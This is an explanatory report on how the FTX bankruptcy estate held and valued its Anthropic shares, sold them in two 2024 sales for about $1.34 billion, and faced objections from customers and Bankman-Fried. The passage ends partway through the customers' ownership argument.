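# The FTX bankruptcy estate's Anthropic shares: how they were held, sold and disputed

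## How a bankruptcy estate came to own part of Anthropic

In October 2021 a company controlled by Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, invested $500 million in Anthropic, a start-up in its first year that later developed the Claude AI models. Thirteen months later Bankman-Fried's companies went bankrupt, and control of the investment passed to John J. Ray III, a specialist in running failed companies. Ray's team sold all of the shares in 2024 for about $1.34 billion. Bankman-Fried and some FTX customers objected. The dispute is about when the team sold the shares, at what price, and whose money had bought them. These issues depend on how US bankruptcy law treats a failed company's assets and debts.

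### The collapse and the estate

FTX ran an exchange where customers deposited cash and cryptocurrency to trade. Alameda Research, which Bankman-Fried had founded two years before FTX, traded for its owners' profit. He owned 90% of it and his colleague Gary Wang owned the rest. On 2 November 2022 the news site CoinDesk reported that a large part of Alameda's assets consisted of a token that FTX had issued. Customers rushed to withdraw, and within about a week FTX was about $8 billion short and had stopped paying them. At about 4:30 in the morning of 11 November, after consulting several lawyers and his father, Bankman-Fried agreed to resign (*Declaration of John J. Ray III in Support of Chapter 11 Petitions*, 2022). Ray, who had earlier supervised the bankruptcy of Enron, became chief executive and authorized bankruptcy filings for more than 100 companies. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of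 fraud a year later.

The companies filed in Delaware under Chapter 11 of the US Bankruptcy Code, which lets a company keep control of its property while it arranges to pay its creditors under a court's supervision. When a company files, everything it owns becomes part of an estate, and the company becomes a "debtor". Its managers take on a trustee's duties and run the estate for the creditors first. The owners receive something only if money remains after the creditors are paid. The judge must approve any sale of property outside the ordinary course of business, called a section 363 sale after the section of the Code that covers it.

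Ray described the job in much the same way in *Testimony of Mr. John J. Ray III* (2022), telling a House of Representatives committee that December that his team had "one fundamental goal", to get as much value as possible for FTX's customers and creditors. The duty also shaped the contracts. Under Clifton Bay Investments' *Purchase and Sale Agreement* (2024), which covered the estate's first sale of Anthropic shares, the seller could withdraw if its board decided that going ahead could conflict with its fiduciary duties.

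The seller, Clifton Bay Investments LLC, owned the Anthropic shares; neither FTX nor the main Alameda company did. Clifton Bay, formerly Alameda Research Ventures LLC, held venture investments. To Ray's knowledge, Bankman-Fried owned about 67% of it, and Wang and another FTX co-founder, Nishad Singh, owned the rest. As owners, all three ranked behind every creditor for payment.

FTX's customers had not been customers of Clifton Bay, and the court joined the debtors' cases for procedural purposes only, so each debtor kept its own estate. Money from the shares could still reach those customers through debts between the companies. Clifton Bay's balance sheet for 30 September 2022 showed $1.49 billion of investments, $245,000 of cash and $1.52 billion owed to affiliates, of which $1.4 billion was due to Alameda Research Ltd. On these figures, Clifton Bay had bought its portfolio almost entirely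 with money from other companies in the group, and the proceeds from selling it would go back to those companies. Ray told Congress that Alameda had been able to borrow funds held at FTX.com "without any effective limits". Whether customers' deposits paid for the Anthropic shares in particular is a separate dispute. The balance sheet may be unreliable, because Bankman-Fried's management produced it and nobody had audited it. Ray declared that he had no confidence in it.

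### Why customers had claims in dollars

Customers thought of themselves as owning coins. They filed millions of claims, counted in quantities of bitcoin and other tokens, and many wanted the coins back or their current price. Under section 502(b) of the Bankruptcy Code, however, a court values a claim as of the petition date, the day of the bankruptcy filing. For all but one of the main group of debtors, that was 11 November 2022. FTX's own failure had just helped push cryptocurrency prices down, so using that date gave the claims a low value.

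In his *Memorandum Opinion and Order*, Judge John Dorsey of the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the District of Delaware describes how he applied the rule. The debtors proposed a table of dollar prices for 1,321 digital assets and ordinary currencies. One of their experts calculated a weighted median of prices from exchanges he considered trustworthy, with weights drawn from the 60 minutes before the petition. A second expert then lowered some prices, either because the debtors held more of a token than the market could absorb or because a contract barred its sale until a later date. At a hearing on 31 January 2024, Dorsey overruled the objections then before him and accepted the method. None of those objectors had offered their own evidence of what the coins were worth.

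Three objectors had postponed until March their dispute over MAPS, OXY and SRM, obscure tokens of which the debtors held more than 95% of the supply. Dorsey rejected the first model used by the debtors' expert, partly because it produced discounts above 100%. He accepted her revised discounts of 18.6% for SRM, 99.9% for OXY and 100% for MAPS, which left MAPS claims with no value in the bankruptcy.

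The effect was simpler for holders of better-known coins. If a customer had left a coin on FTX that was worth $1,000 on the petition date and $3,000 by the time of the hearing, the claim was for $1,000. But the debtors' own property could still gain or lose value, and an Anthropic share would bring in whatever a buyer paid on the day it was sold. A rise in Anthropic's share price therefore increased the money available to pay claims without increasing the claims themselves.

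### From a contract to 44.5 million shares

In October 2021, Alameda Research Ventures signed what the parties called an M-SAFE, a version of the "simple agreement for future equity" that many start-ups use, instead of buying shares. In an ordinary agreement of this kind, the investor pays at once but gets shares only when the company next sells stock at a fixed price. The contract then converts into shares at that price, or at a lower one if the terms allow it. Until then, the investor earns no interest and has no date for repayment. The arrangement lets a young company raise money before anyone has agreed on what it is worth.

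Clifton Bay Investments listed the documents governing its stake in a schedule attached to the 2024 sale contract. The schedule dates both the M-SAFE and the agreement to purchase it to 5 October 2021. It also lists amendments to the purchase agreement from 4 March and 27 April 2022, but does not describe what they changed. The M-SAFE then converted into Series B preferred stock, the class of Anthropic shares that the estate later sold. The schedule also lists the agreements that bound Clifton Bay as an Anthropic shareholder, which gave Anthropic some say over any transfer.

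Clifton Bay paid $499,999,900 for a reported 44,539,240 shares, or about $11.23 a share. Those shares made up 13.56% of Anthropic after the Series B round, which implies that the company had about 328 million shares in total. At the price Clifton Bay paid, Anthropic was worth roughly $3.7 billion.

By January 2024 the stake had shrunk to 7.84%. Unchained, a cryptocurrency news outlet, took that figure from the debtors' request for permission to sell, and explained that Anthropic had since issued new shares to investors in several funding rounds. The percentage is "fully diluted", meaning that it counts options and similar rights as though their holders had already converted them into shares. Dividing Clifton Bay's 44.5 million shares by 0.0784 now gives a total of about 568 million. If both percentages use the same basis, Anthropic had added some 240 million shares, an increase of 73%, and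 Clifton Bay's portion had fallen by 42% although it still held all its shares.

This is called dilution, and it does not necessarily mean a loss. The new investors paid Anthropic for their stakes, so a smaller percentage of the richer company can be worth more than the larger percentage was before. Whether the estate made a profit depended on the price per share. Its break-even price stayed at $11.23, and the first buyers in 2024 paid about $30.

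Some press accounts run the two percentages together. According to cryptonewz (2024), FTX and Alameda "jointly purchased an 8% stake" for $500 million in 2021. The buyer was one company, and 8% is roughly what remained more than two years later. The arithmetic rules the claim out as well. Had the stake started at 8% and suffered the same dilution, it would have stood at about 4.6% in January 2024. An 8% purchase would also mean that Anthropic was worth $6.25 billion at the outset, and so would understate how good a price Bankman-Fried's company had obtained. (The same article places the bankruptcy court in New York.)

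### How Ray's team found the stake, and at what figure

When Ray took over the group, it could not produce a reliable list of what it owned. He told the court on 17 November 2022 that the main Alameda and venture companies had not kept complete books and records of their investments. His staff were rebuilding the balance sheets "bottom-up" from records of cash leaving the debtors' accounts, and looked to third parties for evidence of what the cash had bought. In December Ray said nearly 500 investments lacked complete documentation.

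Anthropic was one of the easier assets to find. A diagram at the back of the November declaration, filed six days after the bankruptcy, sorts the group's companies into four "silos" and names typical assets of each. Anthropic is first in the list of venture investments, ahead of the better-known Sequoia Capital. Ray does not explain how his team found the stake, but a single payment of half a billion dollars would have been hard to miss in the cash records. The diagram was the estate's first listing of the stake, and it gives no dollar amount for Anthropic or any other asset.

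The press made the $500 million figure public in the same month. Blockworks' *Is Amazon’s investment in Anthropic a win for FTX creditors?* credits it to the *Financial Times*. The figure was the amount invested, and nobody was then offering it as an estimate of what the stake would sell for. Ray's remarks to Congress would have led a creditor to expect less. He said FTX's companies had gone on a "spending binge" from late 2021, putting about $5 billion into businesses and investments, many of which might be worth only a fraction of their cost.

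In January 2023 a lawyer for the debtors, Andrew Dietderich, told Judge Dorsey that the new management was preparing to sell more than 300 "non-strategic" investments with a book value of over $4.6 billion, as PYMNTS reported. That book value was largely a record of what Bankman-Fried's companies had spent. The debtors filed their formal schedules of assets that March and replaced them with amended ones on 31 August. FTX's *Global Notes and Statements of Limitations, Methodology, and Disclaimers* (2023) explains that the amended schedules list publicly traded securities at market value on the petition date. They list other investments, apart from the group's own subsidiaries, "at the funded amount or recorded cost", with a warning that the current market value might be materially different. Anthropic was a private company, so that rule put its shares in the schedules at about $500 million,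 the October 2021 price.

The debtors said they worked this way because fresh valuations of everything they owned would have been prohibitively expensive. In the same notes, they said the books of the Alameda and venture companies had been improperly maintained or never prepared, and that the people responsible for them were facing criminal charges, had pleaded guilty or would not talk to the new management. Mary Cilia, the chief financial officer who signed the schedules, had not checked each amount herself and, according to the notes, could not have.

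The amended schedules still recorded private holdings at what the old management had paid, although they appeared nine months after ChatGPT's launch set off a rush of investment in AI. They showed creditors that the estate had put half a billion dollars into an AI company, but not what a buyer would now pay for the stake. When Amazon announced in September 2023 that it would invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic, Blockworks was still describing the stake as a $500 million investment.

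## The estate's case for waiting in 2023 and selling in 2024

### The sale that stopped in June 2023

The debtors first tried to sell the Anthropic shares in the first half of 2023. Perella Weinberg Partners, their investment bank, let potential buyers study private information about the stake for several months. In June, the bank told bidders that the sale was on hold. Bloomberg Law's *FTX Said to Halt Sale of Stake in Buzzy AI Startup Anthropic* (2023) reported the pause on 27 June, citing unnamed sources.

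CryptoSlate's *FTX pauses sale of stake in AI firm Anthropic* noted that FTX had made no announcement and that the sources had not explained the decision. The following February, *FTX Seeks to Sell 8% Stake in Anthropic for Sake of 'Shareholders'* (2024) reported the debtors' new request to sell and mentioned the pause, but gave no reason for it.

The debtors kept selling other assets. That spring the court had let them sell an interest in a Sequoia Capital fund for about $45 million and a stake in the crypto company Mysten Labs for about $96 million. On 28 June, the day after Bloomberg's report, it approved the sale of another fund interest for $19.6 million. So the pause seems to have been specific to Anthropic. FTX's *Disclosure Statement for Debtors' Joint Chapter 11 Plan of Reorganization* (2024), which the debtors filed in May 2024 to explain their repayment plan to creditors, lists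 these sales. It also contains the nearest thing to a rationale for waiting, a remark that Chapter 11 had given the debtors "runway to monetize illiquid and volatile investments gradually over time". But the remark is general and was made a month after the first Anthropic sale closed, so it is weak evidence of what Ray's team was thinking in June 2023.

Whatever its motive for pausing the sale, the estate earned more by waiting. Semafor, a news site, reported in early June 2023 that FTX hoped to get "hundreds of millions" of dollars for the shares, according to CoinDesk's *FTX Pauses Sale of $500M Stake in AI Firm Anthropic* (2023). Semafor valued Anthropic at $4.6 billion, according to *FTX Pauses Sale of $500 Million Stake in Anthropic AI*, a blog post by the software vendor Weam. Clifton Bay's share of the company that month was between the 13.56% it started with and the 7.84% it had in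 January 2024, so at Semafor's valuation the stake was worth between about $360 million and $620 million. The estate eventually received $1.34 billion, more than double the higher figure. This doesn't prove the estate foresaw the higher price, since it may have paused only because the bids were too low.

### The request to sell in pieces

On 2 February 2024 the debtors changed approach and asked Judge Dorsey for standing permission to sell any number of the shares, privately or by auction, whenever they judged the moment right. They redacted their target price from the public version of the request, presumably because bidders who knew it would have little reason to offer more.

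Anthropic was then raising money. It had sought $750 million in December at a valuation of around $18 billion, according to Blockworks' *FTX wants to unload $1.4B Anthropic stake*. It also adopted a new certificate of incorporation on 29 January and new shareholder agreements on 30 January. Such documents usually accompany a share issue. Three days later, the debtors filed their motion to sell "in conjunction with Anthropic's capital raising efforts", when investors would have a recent price to go by and some would presumably want more shares than Anthropic was issuing.

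The debtors also argued in the motion that, with so many shares to sell, they needed to be able to sell portions "at different times, and by different means". They added that prices for young AI companies could be volatile and that the value of the shares had changed a great deal since the bankruptcy filing. If demand peaked, they might not have time to file a separate motion for each sale and wait out the notice period, according to the passages quoted in The Block's *Judge approves FTX plan to sell $1B stake in AI startup Anthropic*.

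The argument about speed was weaker than it sounds, because the new procedures saved only a few days. The debtors' ordinary private sales in 2023 and early 2024 had generally taken 20 to 25 days from motion to approval, and the first Anthropic sale under the new procedures took 17 days. The debtors probably gained more from settling the legal terms before they approached buyers.

Volatility was the more serious argument, though it does not favour selling on its own, since a volatile price may also rise. It matters more when the seller has fixed debts, as the estate did, because the law had frozen customers' claims at their dollar value in November 2022. By February 2024 the debtors expected to have enough to pay those claims in full, and a fall in Anthropic's value could put that at risk. A rise would help customers too, but only through payments on top of their claims. The plan the debtors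 proposed that May offered most creditors interest at 9% a year, and possibly payments from a supplemental fund.

According to the disclosure statement, FTX expected to have $12.8 billion in cash by the end of September 2024, against about $11.2 billion of claims from customers and other non-governmental creditors. The first sale of Anthropic shares supplied more than half of the $1.6 billion difference, and a cautious manager would want that money in cash.

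But the same document shows that the debtors had some choice. They planned to raise another $2.1 billion to $3.9 billion after September, including $1.0 billion to $1.8 billion from venture investments, and were willing to hold some assets for a "reasonable period of time" if market conditions favoured it. They could have included part of the Anthropic stake among those assets. At the February hearing, their lawyer, Andrew Dietderich, described a simpler policy of "selling everything and putting the money in the bank".

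### What the court had to decide

Section 363 requires notice and a hearing but sets no standard for approving a sale, so courts have developed one. The leading case, *In re Lionel Corp.* (1983), also concerned a block of shares. Lionel, a bankrupt toy company, wanted to sell its 82% holding in a healthy electronics manufacturer. A federal appeals court in New York refused to allow the sale because the only real reason for it was that the creditors' committee insisted. The court held that a debtor must have a sound business reason to sell. It told judges to consider, among other things, how the price compared with any appraisal, how much of the estate the asset represented and whether its value was rising or falling.

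Delaware's bankruptcy judges apply the same test, and also look for a fair price, adequate notice and a buyer acting in good faith. If the managers had a sensible reason to sell and followed a fair process, a judge will normally let them, even if holding on might also have been sensible. With a rising asset like Anthropic, as with Lionel's shares, the question is why to sell now. The debtors had their own reasons, which were market volatility and the timing of Anthropic's fundraising.

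After the court approved the procedures, each sale still required several steps. Under the March agreement, the debtors had to file a notice with the court within two business days of signing. Each buyer had to fill in a questionnaire. Creditors then had a chance to object. Blockworks' *FTX to sell $884M of Anthropic shares* reported that the deadline for the first sale was 1 April, ten days after the notice. The judge also had to sign an order for that sale, using a form he had approved in advance. Buyers could ask him to find that they had acted in good faith, which would generally protect their purchases if somebody later won an appeal.

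FTX consulted creditors mainly through the official committee of unsecured creditors and an ad hoc committee of customers outside the United States. It says it held regular calls and meetings with both and had a policy of involving creditors "in all major decisions". The ad hoc committee's members held more than $3.8 billion of claims, so the price mattered to them.

The sources give different dates for Dorsey's approval of the procedures. The press reported that he approved them at a hearing on 22 February, where the debtors settled an objection from one group of customers by adding language about creditors' rights. The disclosure statement gives 23 February and cites court docket entries 7908 and 8215, but the sale agreement dates entry 8215 to 29 February. A motion that the debtors filed on 22 February is number 7853, so 7908 fits the following day. Most likely Dorsey ruled from the bench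 on the 22nd, signed an order on the 23rd and replaced it with a revised version on the 29th.

### Twenty-four buyers at one price

Clifton Bay signed its first sale agreement on 22 March 2024. It sold 29,465,891 shares, about two-thirds of its holding, to 24 buyers. All of them paid $30.0045 a share, for a total of $884.1 million.

| Buyer | Shares | Cost | Portion of the sale |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
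| ATIC Third International Investment Company (Mubadala) | 16,664,167 | $500.0 million | 56.6% |
| Jane Street | 3,332,833 | $100.0 million | 11.3% |
| Fidelity funds | 1,499,775 | $45.0 million | 5.1% |
| HOF Capital | 999,850 | $30.0 million | 3.4% |
| Ford Foundation, Nathan Cummings Foundation and Omidyar Network | 249,961 | $7.5 million | 0.8% |
| Seventeen others | 6,719,305 | $201.6 million | 22.8% |

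ATIC belongs to Mubadala, an investment company owned by the Abu Dhabi government. Jane Street is the trading firm where Bankman-Fried worked for three years before he founded Alameda. The Block's *FTX to sell two-thirds of Anthropic stake for $884 million* puts the Fidelity purchase at $50 million, but the share count and price in the agreement come to $45 million. Among the small buyers, the Ford Foundation spent about $5 million, the philanthropic investment firm Omidyar Network spent $1.5 million, and the Nathan Cummings Foundation spent $1 million. Most of the rest were venture funds and companies set up to pool investors' money for this purchase.

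Where the agreement required the buyers to act as a group, those taking at least half of the shares could decide for everyone, and ATIC alone was taking more than half.

Under the agreement, the estate could keep soliciting offers until the judge signed the sale order. If a new bidder offered more per share, Clifton Bay Investments could cut the allotments of the buyers who were paying least. It had to warn them first, and they could keep their shares by raising their price. Since all 24 buyers were paying the same price, any cut would have been in proportion to their purchases. If someone had offered $32 a share for 3 million shares, for example, the estate could have taken about a tenth of each buyer's allotment or used some of the 15 million shares it had not yet sold. Buyers who lost shares this way would have received no compensation, and each side would have paid its own costs.

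The estate could also back out of the sale. It had the right to cancel if the sale could conflict with its board's duties, and until the last closing it could pursue any other deal that it believed would bring in more. The buyers had no equivalent right to leave for a better investment. If Anthropic's value had jumped in late March, Ray's team could have refused to sell at $30.

The original buyers seem to have kept the deal, since the disclosure statement reports the same number of shares and the same total as the March agreement. Dorsey approved the sale on 8 April and it closed that day. For the 17 days before that, anyone following the case could see the price and the terms on which the estate would accept a higher one. This is decent evidence that $30 a share was close to the most the estate could get, though the market was restricted. Buyers had to meet legal tests of wealth and experience,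 and Anthropic had a say in who became a shareholder.

The buyers also acknowledged that the estate might know important things about Anthropic that the public did not, and that it had no duty to share them. They gave up any right to cancel the purchase or seek damages on that ground. Such waivers are common when a shareholder in a private company sells to professional investors. The waiver let Ray pay the proceeds to creditors without worrying that a disappointed buyer would want the money back. Clifton Bay, the seller, did not give the buyers a similar waiver for information they had and it lacked.

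The disclosure statement describes the price as "a premium of over 267%" above what Clifton Bay had paid, which overstates the gain. The shares had cost about $11.23 each, so the price of $30.0045 was 2.67 times the cost, a premium of 167%.

### The remaining third

On 31 May 2024 the debtors gave notice that they had agreed to sell the rest of their shares for $452.2 million. The March sale had left them with 15,073,349 of the original 44,539,240 shares, so the price was about $30 each. G Squared, a venture capital firm, led the purchase with about $135 million, enough for 4.5 million shares at that price. More than 20 other funds took the remainder.

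Some coverage misreported these figures. BeInCrypto's *Bankrupt FTX to Earn $800 Million from Anthropic Stake Sale* (2024) mistook G Squared's 4.5 million shares for the whole sale. It put the likely total from all the Anthropic shares at about $800 million, less than the March sale alone had raised. Haqshanas's *FTX Estate Sells Off Remaining Anthropic Holdings Amid Bankruptcy Proceedings* correctly gives the size of the sale as 15 million shares. The two sales together raised $1.336 billion.

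The second sale needed its own court order, which the debtors were still waiting for on 2 June. They completed it later in 2024.

The debtors had asked for permission to sell the shares in parts so that they could take advantage of changes in the market. But the price hardly moved in the ten weeks between the two agreements, so holding back a third of the shares until May earned them nothing extra. Selling in two parts may have made the sale easier to manage, since the shares were split between two groups of more than 20 buyers each.

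### How $30 compared with Anthropic's value in 2024

The estate's 7.84% holding in January 2024 implied a total of about 568 million Anthropic shares. At $30.0045 each, they were worth $17.0 billion.

Press estimates from the time fall on either side of that. The reports from December 2023 valued Anthropic at about $18 billion, or $31.68 a share. On that basis, the estate sold at a 5% discount and gave up about $75 million across the two sales. But in February 2024 *The New York Times* reported a valuation of $15 billion, as Blockworks' *FTX can sell its Anthropic stake, judge rules* noted. That comes to $26.40 a share and would mean the estate's buyers overpaid by 14%.

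Even the 5% discount may be overstated, because valuations announced during a fundraising often include the money the company is about to receive. If the $18 billion included the $750 million that Anthropic was seeking, and the January share count did not yet include the new shares, the price falls to $30.36 per share and the estate's discount to about 1%.

A better comparison would be the price per share that Anthropic charged its own new investors that winter, but the sale agreement does not give it, and the press reported only values for the whole company. Two dozen buyers bidding independently are unlikely to have all arrived at the estate's price of $30.0045. The estate may have taken the figure from Anthropic's funding round, since companies often set the price of new preferred stock to four decimal places, or its bankers may have chosen one price for everybody.

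Some discount would have been normal. The estate was selling Series B stock, an older class, and investors often pay less for older preferred shares because the newest class tends to carry a larger guaranteed payout if the company is sold at a low price. The buyers also took the shares "as is", with no promises about Anthropic's business and no right to complain about information the seller had withheld. A discount of 5% or less on those terms does not suggest a distressed sale. The estate got roughly what the shares were worth by the valuations of early 2024, although Anthropic's share price later rose far higher.

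## Anthropic's rights and interests as the issuer

The estate could not simply sell its shares to the highest bidder, partly because Anthropic had a say in who became a shareholder. Private companies, unlike listed ones, usually have this say through their charter documents and the contracts investors sign when they invest. Such rules applied to Clifton Bay before it went bankrupt, and Anthropic, as the issuer, had an interest in keeping those rules in force through a sale in bankruptcy court.

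### The documents behind the shares

The schedule to Clifton Bay Investments' March 2024 sale agreement lists five documents besides the M-SAFE papers. It gives only their titles and dates, so the right-hand column below describes what documents with these titles usually do at a venture-backed start-up.

| Document | Date of version | Usual function |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate of incorporation | 29 January 2024 | Creates each class of stock and fixes its votes, its payout if the company is sold and its conversion into common stock |
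| Bylaws | 30 March 2023 | Set the company's internal rules, sometimes including limits on transferring shares |
| Investors' rights agreement | 30 January 2024 | Gives larger investors financial information and a chance to buy into later rounds |
| Voting agreement | 30 January 2024 | Settles who picks the directors, and obliges holders to go along with a sale of the company that the required majorities approve |
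| Right of first refusal and co-sale agreement | 30 January 2024 | Lets the company and its investors buy shares that a founder wants to sell, or lets investors sell alongside the founder |

The four January documents date from the week of the debtors' motion to sell. The bylaws took effect more than four months after the bankruptcy.

The bylaws may have given Anthropic its strongest control over share transfers. In a public notice first posted in February 2026, Anthropic (2026) said its bylaws restrict transfers of both common and preferred stock, and that any sale its board has not approved is "void and will not be recognized on our books and records". Someone who bought shares without that approval would have no rights as a stockholder.

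That notice describes the 2026 bylaws, and the March 2023 version may have been less strict. Under section 202 of Delaware's corporation law, a transfer restriction that a company adopts after issuing shares binds existing holders only if they agreed to it or voted for it. Clifton Bay already held its shares by March 2023, so if the board-approval rule was new then, the estate could have argued that the rule did not cover them.

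It is also unclear whether Anthropic had a right of first refusal over the estate's shares, which would have let it buy them on the terms an outsider had offered before the outsider could. The title of the January 2024 agreement might suggest that it did. In the model documents that many US venture deals start from, however, the right applies to shares owned by founders and other key holders, and investors like Clifton Bay benefit from it. Anthropic may have used different terms or put a similar right in its bylaws.

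### What "free and clear" removed

The estate sold the shares "free and clear", a bankruptcy term meaning that the buyer takes property without other people's claims on it. Those people can usually seek payment from the sale proceeds instead. This protection mattered to buyers because some customers said their deposits had paid for the shares.

The sale would remove liens from the shares, and the contract defines "lien" very broadly. The term covers debts secured on the shares, options, rights of first refusal, restrictive covenants and restrictions "of any kind". That wording alone would have removed Anthropic's controls too, but the contract exempts "permitted encumbrances", which include any transfer restrictions in the shareholder documents or printed on the share certificates.

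The exemption does not mention rights of first refusal by name, so it is arguable whether they count as transfer restrictions. The question hardly mattered for later resales, because each buyer accepted all the shareholder documents "as though such Purchaser was an original party thereto". If Jane Street had resold its shares a month later, it would have faced the same rules as Clifton Bay.

Buyers also promised to sign any papers Anthropic requested to make them parties to those documents. Anthropic needed this promise because it had not signed the sale agreement, which gave outsiders no rights. It could not have sued a buyer under that agreement, but it could have enforced a shareholder agreement that the buyer had joined. Under another clause, the sale agreement prevails if it conflicts with the shareholder documents. Since Anthropic was not a party, that clause would have applied only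 between Clifton Bay and the buyers.

The "transfer documents" for completing the sale include Anthropic's consent and a three-way agreement between Clifton Bay, the buyer and Anthropic. But the contract does not list that consent among its closing conditions, which cover only the notice to the court, the judge's order and each side's own promises. On a strict reading, a buyer might have had to close even if Anthropic refused. Few buyers, though, would have wanted to pay $30 a share while Anthropic declined to recognize them as stockholders. The first sale closed on the day Judge Dorsey approved it, so Anthropic had almost certainly agreed by then.

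The buyers acknowledged that neither Anthropic nor the estate had to share what it knew. Neither vouched for anything the buyers had learned about Anthropic.

### How far the estate could have overridden Anthropic

Bankruptcy law overrides some restrictions. Under section 541(c) of the Bankruptcy Code, a debtor's property enters the estate even if a contract forbids the debtor to transfer it, so Anthropic could not have used such a contract to keep the shares out of the estate. Section 363(l) lets an estate sell property despite a clause that would take it away because the owner has gone bankrupt. If Anthropic's documents had allowed it to cancel Clifton Bay's shares on a bankruptcy filing, the estate could probably have sold the shares anyway.

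An ordinary restriction that applies to every shareholder, solvent or not, is harder to avoid. In *Integrated Solutions v. Service Support Specialties* (1997), a bankruptcy trustee had sold a failed company's legal claims although New Jersey law did not allow their transfer. The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court whose rulings bind Delaware's bankruptcy judges, held that the trustee had no more power to sell the claims than the company had. Another appeals court had reasoned the same way in *In re Schauer* (1987), which is closer to Anthropic's situation because members of a farm cooperative could transfer their certificates only with the board's consent.

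The estate could have replied that section 363(f) allows a sale free of someone else's interest in the property on any of five grounds. These include that the other party consents, that its interest is in genuine dispute, and that a court could make it accept money instead. The Third Circuit reads "interest" broadly. In *In re Trans World Airlines* (2003), it let the airline's buyer take the assets free of employees' discrimination claims. But Anthropic could have argued that money was no substitute for the right to choose its shareholders, which has no obvious price. A right of first refusal would have been more vulnerable. Some bankruptcy judges have refused to enforce such rights in leases because outsiders bid less when someone else can take the deal from them.

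Judge Dorsey did not have to resolve these questions, because the estate left the transfer restrictions in place and provided for Anthropic's consent. The objection the press reported at the February hearing came from customers. The sale is therefore not a precedent for selling a private company's shares when the company refuses consent.

No one seems to have used a right of first refusal to take shares from the March buyers, who apparently kept everything they bought. Either Anthropic had no such right over this stock or it chose not to use it, though the sale agreement records no waiver. Buying all the shares in the March sale would have cost Anthropic $884 million, more than the $750 million it had been trying to raise for itself.

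### Who received the money, and why timing mattered to Anthropic

Anthropic received none of the $1.34 billion. Under the March agreement, each buyer wired its payment to Clifton Bay, and the estate used the proceeds of its sales to pay creditors. Alameda had paid Anthropic $500 million for the shares in 2021. Anthropic issued no new shares in the 2024 sales, so they did not dilute existing shareholders.

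Some press reports blurred the distinction between Anthropic issuing new shares and the estate selling existing ones. The Decoder's *OpenAI rival Anthropic seeks new investors* described the company as ruling out "accepting funds" from Saudi Arabia, although the buyers' money would go to the estate, not Anthropic. Grigera Naón (2026), in *Sam Bankman-Fried’s former employer Jane Street could share in $35 billion windfall*, correctly says that the bankruptcy administrators sold the shares to raise money for customers. The article also says Jane Street spent the whole $1.34 billion, but the firm paid $100 million in the March sale. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed for its public offering, makes the same distinction, stating that the company gets nothing from shares that existing stockholders sell.

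Anthropic had a financial reason to care when the estate sold its shares. At the $18 billion valuation reported in December 2023, the estate's 7.84% stake was worth about $1.4 billion, nearly twice the value of the stock Anthropic was trying to sell. If the estate had sold quickly at a steep discount, investors could have bought Anthropic shares more cheaply from the estate than in the company's own funding round.

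In their motion, the debtors proposed to avoid that conflict by selling at "optimal and appropriate" times after Anthropic's fundraising, Blockworks reported. Investors who wanted more stock could then buy it from the estate without Anthropic issuing any, and the estate could find buyers who had already studied the company.

How much Anthropic actively helped is less clear. The debtors wrote the motion, and a seller only needs to know when a company's funding round takes place to sell after it. Anthropic's consent to the transfers is better evidence of cooperation, but it does not show that the company recruited any buyers.

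### Which buyers Anthropic would accept

In March 2024 CNBC, citing unnamed sources, reported on how Anthropic was screening possible buyers, and several outlets repeated the story. Reuters' *Anthropic weighs slate of sovereign wealth funds to acquire FTX's $1 bln stake* said the company had privately ruled out Saudi Arabia. The Decoder gave national security as the reason, and said the founders could reject investors but were not involved in the fundraising. PYMNTS's *FTX's Stake in Anthropic Draws Sovereign Wealth Fund Investors* added that the founders had told bankers they would not object to other state funds, including Abu Dhabi's Mubadala.

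These accounts all come from CNBC, so their agreement does not corroborate the story. Parts of it are consistent with the sale agreement, which provides for Anthropic's consent, although the company held that right, not its founders personally. Mubadala's investment company also bought more than half of the shares in the March sale. The evidence that Saudi Arabia was excluded is much weaker. No Saudi state fund is among the 24 buyers, but that would also be true if none had made an acceptable bid. The national-security explanation comes only from CNBC's sources.

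The list of buyers only partly shows whose money was involved, because many of the buyers were pooled vehicles. Five of the 24 had "Anthropic" in their names, such as Anthropic Pine Road LLC. The agreement names these companies but not their investors. Anthropic may have asked who the investors were, but the agreement does not require the vehicles to tell it.

Anthropic later became much stricter about such vehicles, saying in its 2026 notice that it does not permit special purpose vehicles (companies set up to hold a particular investment) to acquire its stock. In May 2026, the notice named eight trading platforms, including Forge and Hiive, according to Axios' *Anthropic raises alarm over secondary share sales* (2026). Funds run by those two firms had bought about 1.5 million shares from the estate in March 2024 for about $45 million. Anthropic has since cut the list to one firm, neither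 Forge nor Hiive, but warns that removing a name does not amount to approval.

Anthropic's consent was part of the paperwork for the 2024 purchases, so the notice is not a good reason to doubt them. More likely, the company had a looser policy in 2024 or made an exception for the estate. Either would have helped the estate by letting it sell to smaller investors who had no other way to buy.

### Whether the shares carried votes

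Soon after FTX collapsed, a user of the Effective Altruism Forum posted a question titled *If FTX is liquidated, who ends up controlling Anthropic*. One commenter replied that the answer depended on Anthropic's governing documents and that the shares might not carry voting rights. The commenter also predicted, wrongly, that it would be very hard to recover anything close to the purchase price.

Alameda reportedly received non-voting shares, but the sale agreement lists them only as "Series B Preferred Stock" and does not specify whether they carried votes. The voting agreement in the schedule does not settle whether they did, because such agreements can also impose duties on holders without votes, such as cooperating in a sale of the company.

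Anthropic's October 2026 prospectus describes one way a sale can change voting power. The company had a non-voting Class N, held mainly by business partners, which generally converts into voting stock when the holder sells to an unaffiliated buyer. If the estate's shares had worked that way, the 2024 buyers could have gained votes that Clifton Bay never had. However, the share classes in the prospectus are weak evidence of the terms of preferred stock from 2022.

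Even with full voting rights, a 7.84% stake would have been too small to control Anthropic, and the estate then divided it among dozens of buyers. The largest buyer in the March sale, a company owned by Mubadala, bought about 2.9% of Anthropic.

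## The objections of customers and of Bankman-Fried

The main objections to the sale came from some customers, who said the shares were not the estate's to sell, and from Bankman-Fried, who said the estate should have kept them. Neither objection depends on $30 a share having been a bad price in 2024.

### Whether the shares belonged to customers

At the February 2024 hearing, David Adler, a lawyer for a group of FTX customers, argued that the Anthropic shares belonged to customers because their deposits had paid for them. As owners, customers would get the shares back along with any rise in value, rather than the fixed sum owed to creditors.

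The customers' argument had a respectable basis in law. Under section 541(d) of the Bankruptcy Code, if a debtor holds property for someone else's benefit, only the legal title enters the estate. FTX.com's terms of service told customers that they kept title to their digital assets. Courts can also impose a "constructive trust" on property bought with stolen money, treating the wrongdoer as having held it for the victim all along. A jury had convicted Bankman-Fried of defrauding FTX's customers less than four months before the hearing.

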